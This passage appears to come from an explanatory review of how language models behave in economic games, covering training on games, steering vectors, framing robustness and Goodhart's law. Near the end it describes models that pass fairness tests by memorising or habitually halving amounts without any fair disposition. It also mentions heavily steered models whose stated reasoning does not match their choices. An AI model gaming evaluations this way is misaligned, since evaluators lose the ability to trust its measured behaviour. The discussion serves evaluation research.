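In the last test, the models set prices for two competing firms. When the prompt stressed competition, the rational version charged the normal competitive price and the moral version charged well below it. That low price doesn't follow from the formula, because if the rival firm copies whatever price the model sets, both earn most by charging a high one. The moral version may have learned a general association with fair dealing instead of the principle that generated its examples.

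*Pedagogical Games*, a 2026 conference paper, reports the best evidence that training on games can change a model's behavior elsewhere. After a model was trained only on games presented as numbers, with no moral language, its harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments fell by 35% in the best case. They fell after training on repeated public goods games but not after training on two-player games of reciprocity, and only when the difficulty of the games suited the model's ability.

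What a model learns on one task can also make it do worse on another. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) took models through a series of progressively harder games and found that this cut their payoffs in a public goods game with punishment by 27.4%. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) applied moral rewards to the much larger Gemma 2 27B. Its choices in 30 short stories became slightly more ethical, but its accuracy on a standard test of moral judgment fell from 78% to 66.5%.

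### Changing the model's internal activity

As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers. In a technique called steering, researchers can alter these numbers as the model runs and see whether its choice changes. In *Computational Basis of Large Language Models’ Decision Making in Social Simulation*, Ma (2026) measured how the numbers shift when one feature of a dictator game changes, such as a player's sex from male to female, and used these shifts to alter the model's decisions.

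In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B in four main steps.

1. They gave the model two dictator-game prompts that differed in one word, "generous" or "selfish", and recorded its internal activity at the end of each.
2. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activity down into many separate features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas such as "equal" or "minimal".
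3. They looked for features that differed in the same direction between the two prompts across nine pairs of wordings, and kept the 2,048 strongest, about 0.02% of the total.
4. They combined 655 of these features into a "steering vector", f, and added it to the activity, h, while the model read a neutral prompt: h′ = h + αf. A positive α pushes the model towards the "generous" pattern and a negative α towards the "selfish" one.

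Before step 4, they checked that the features affect the choice rather than just correlate with it. With the word "generous" in the prompt, they replaced the values of one group of features with those from the "selfish" prompt, and giving fell by 10.3 percentage points. Doing the same to an equal number of features chosen at random from the rest of the 2,048 lowered giving by 0.6 points.

The vector came from the dictator game but also changed the model's behavior in other games. As sender in the trust game, the unaltered model passed on 16.4% of its money. With α = 1 this rose to 43.2%, and with α = −1 it fell to 2.8%. Contributions to a public good and offers in the ultimatum game moved the same way. Answers to three short arithmetic puzzles barely changed, so the vector doesn't simply make the model write larger numbers.

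This is good evidence that choices in different games depend on some of the same internal processes, at least in this model. The evidence that those processes represent generosity is weaker, because positive steering also raised the smallest offer the model would accept as responder in the ultimatum game, and a more generous player would have no reason to demand more. A tendency to favour equal shares would explain the results better, and so would a tendency to choose the number that is half of the total. The arithmetic puzzles could not reveal the second tendency because their answers are not shares of anything.

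The method also starts from a persona. The model gave 46.4% under the neutral prompt, only 49.1% when the prompt used the word "generous", and 22.1% when it used "selfish", so the vector may mostly reflect what happens inside the model when someone tells it to act selfishly. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the features may be only part of what produces the choice, and that their labels for the features are descriptive.

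Strong steering can push a model outside its normal range of behavior. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), an altruism vector raised the average gift from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100. Moderate steering in the opposite direction made the model slightly more selfish, but stronger steering made it give more again. At the extremes, the model's stated reasoning sometimes did not match its choice, and it occasionally switched between English and Chinese.

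Changing the prompt can sometimes have the same effect as steering the model. Palmer and colleagues (2025), in work from the Federal Reserve Board, made models keep more money in dictator-style games both by steering them and by removing the social context from the description. The success of steering doesn't show whether the choices reflect a disposition, an imitated character or a reaction to wording, because each must have some internal cause.

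### Making choices resist framing

If framing distorts a model's answers, researchers may be able to remove the distortion. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) first measured this distortion in three small open models. They took moral dilemmas, medical triage cases, Supreme Court cases and conflicts between personal obligations, and rewrote them to stress different values, to stress short-term or long-term consequences, or to make one option more vivid. The rewriting changed 28.6% of decisions on average.

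Much of this was ordinary instability. Going by the averages Hwang and colleagues report, paraphrases that added no emphasis changed roughly 18% of decisions, and vivid wording changed no more of them than paraphrasing did. Some of the rewritten cases also seem to alter the facts. In one, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", and a reader could reasonably judge those two posts differently.

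Prompts and existing steering methods did not solve the problem, and some made it worse. Hwang and colleagues' method, VALIGN, edits the model's internal activity instead of retraining the model. It first gives the model a stable statement of values, then pushes the activity towards the choice that fits those values and removes the parts that respond to time and vividness. This consistently reduced the number of changed decisions, which is an improvement only if the model still responds to facts that matter.

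### When the score becomes the target

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops measuring well once people use it as a target. For example, a school that teaches only last year's exam questions raises its marks without teaching the subject.

Suppose a developer rewards a model for splitting money evenly in thousands of dictator games with different sums, currencies and wordings. The model will then split evenly however a researcher phrases the game. But when a manager asks it to divide a $900 bonus between an employee who spent 40 hours on a project and one who spent five, it gives each of them $450, and when a customer asks for a refund on a broken $80 kettle, it gives them $40. The model has learned to halve amounts of money without learning anything about fairness. An even split in the dictator game was at least weak evidence of a fair disposition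 before the training, but it no longer is, because the model would now split evenly with or without one.

Tennant and colleagues' utilitarian copy is a real example of this. In the prisoner's dilemma, its cooperation looked like perfect concern for the total payoff, and the difference between the two was visible only in a game with different payoffs.

This can happen without any developer intending it. Contamination can have a similar effect if a model learns the expected answers from published studies. Developers would have more reason to train on the games if they became official tests, since a company's product might then have to pass them. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* in effect proposes such tests by recommending dictator, trust and public goods games for evaluating how AI systems act when interests conflict.

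Evaluators could keep some of their games secret to catch models that have memorised particular answers. But a model that halves out of habit would still pass any secret game in which half is the right amount. The secret games would have to include cases like the bonus and the kettle, where the habit and the principle lead to different answers.
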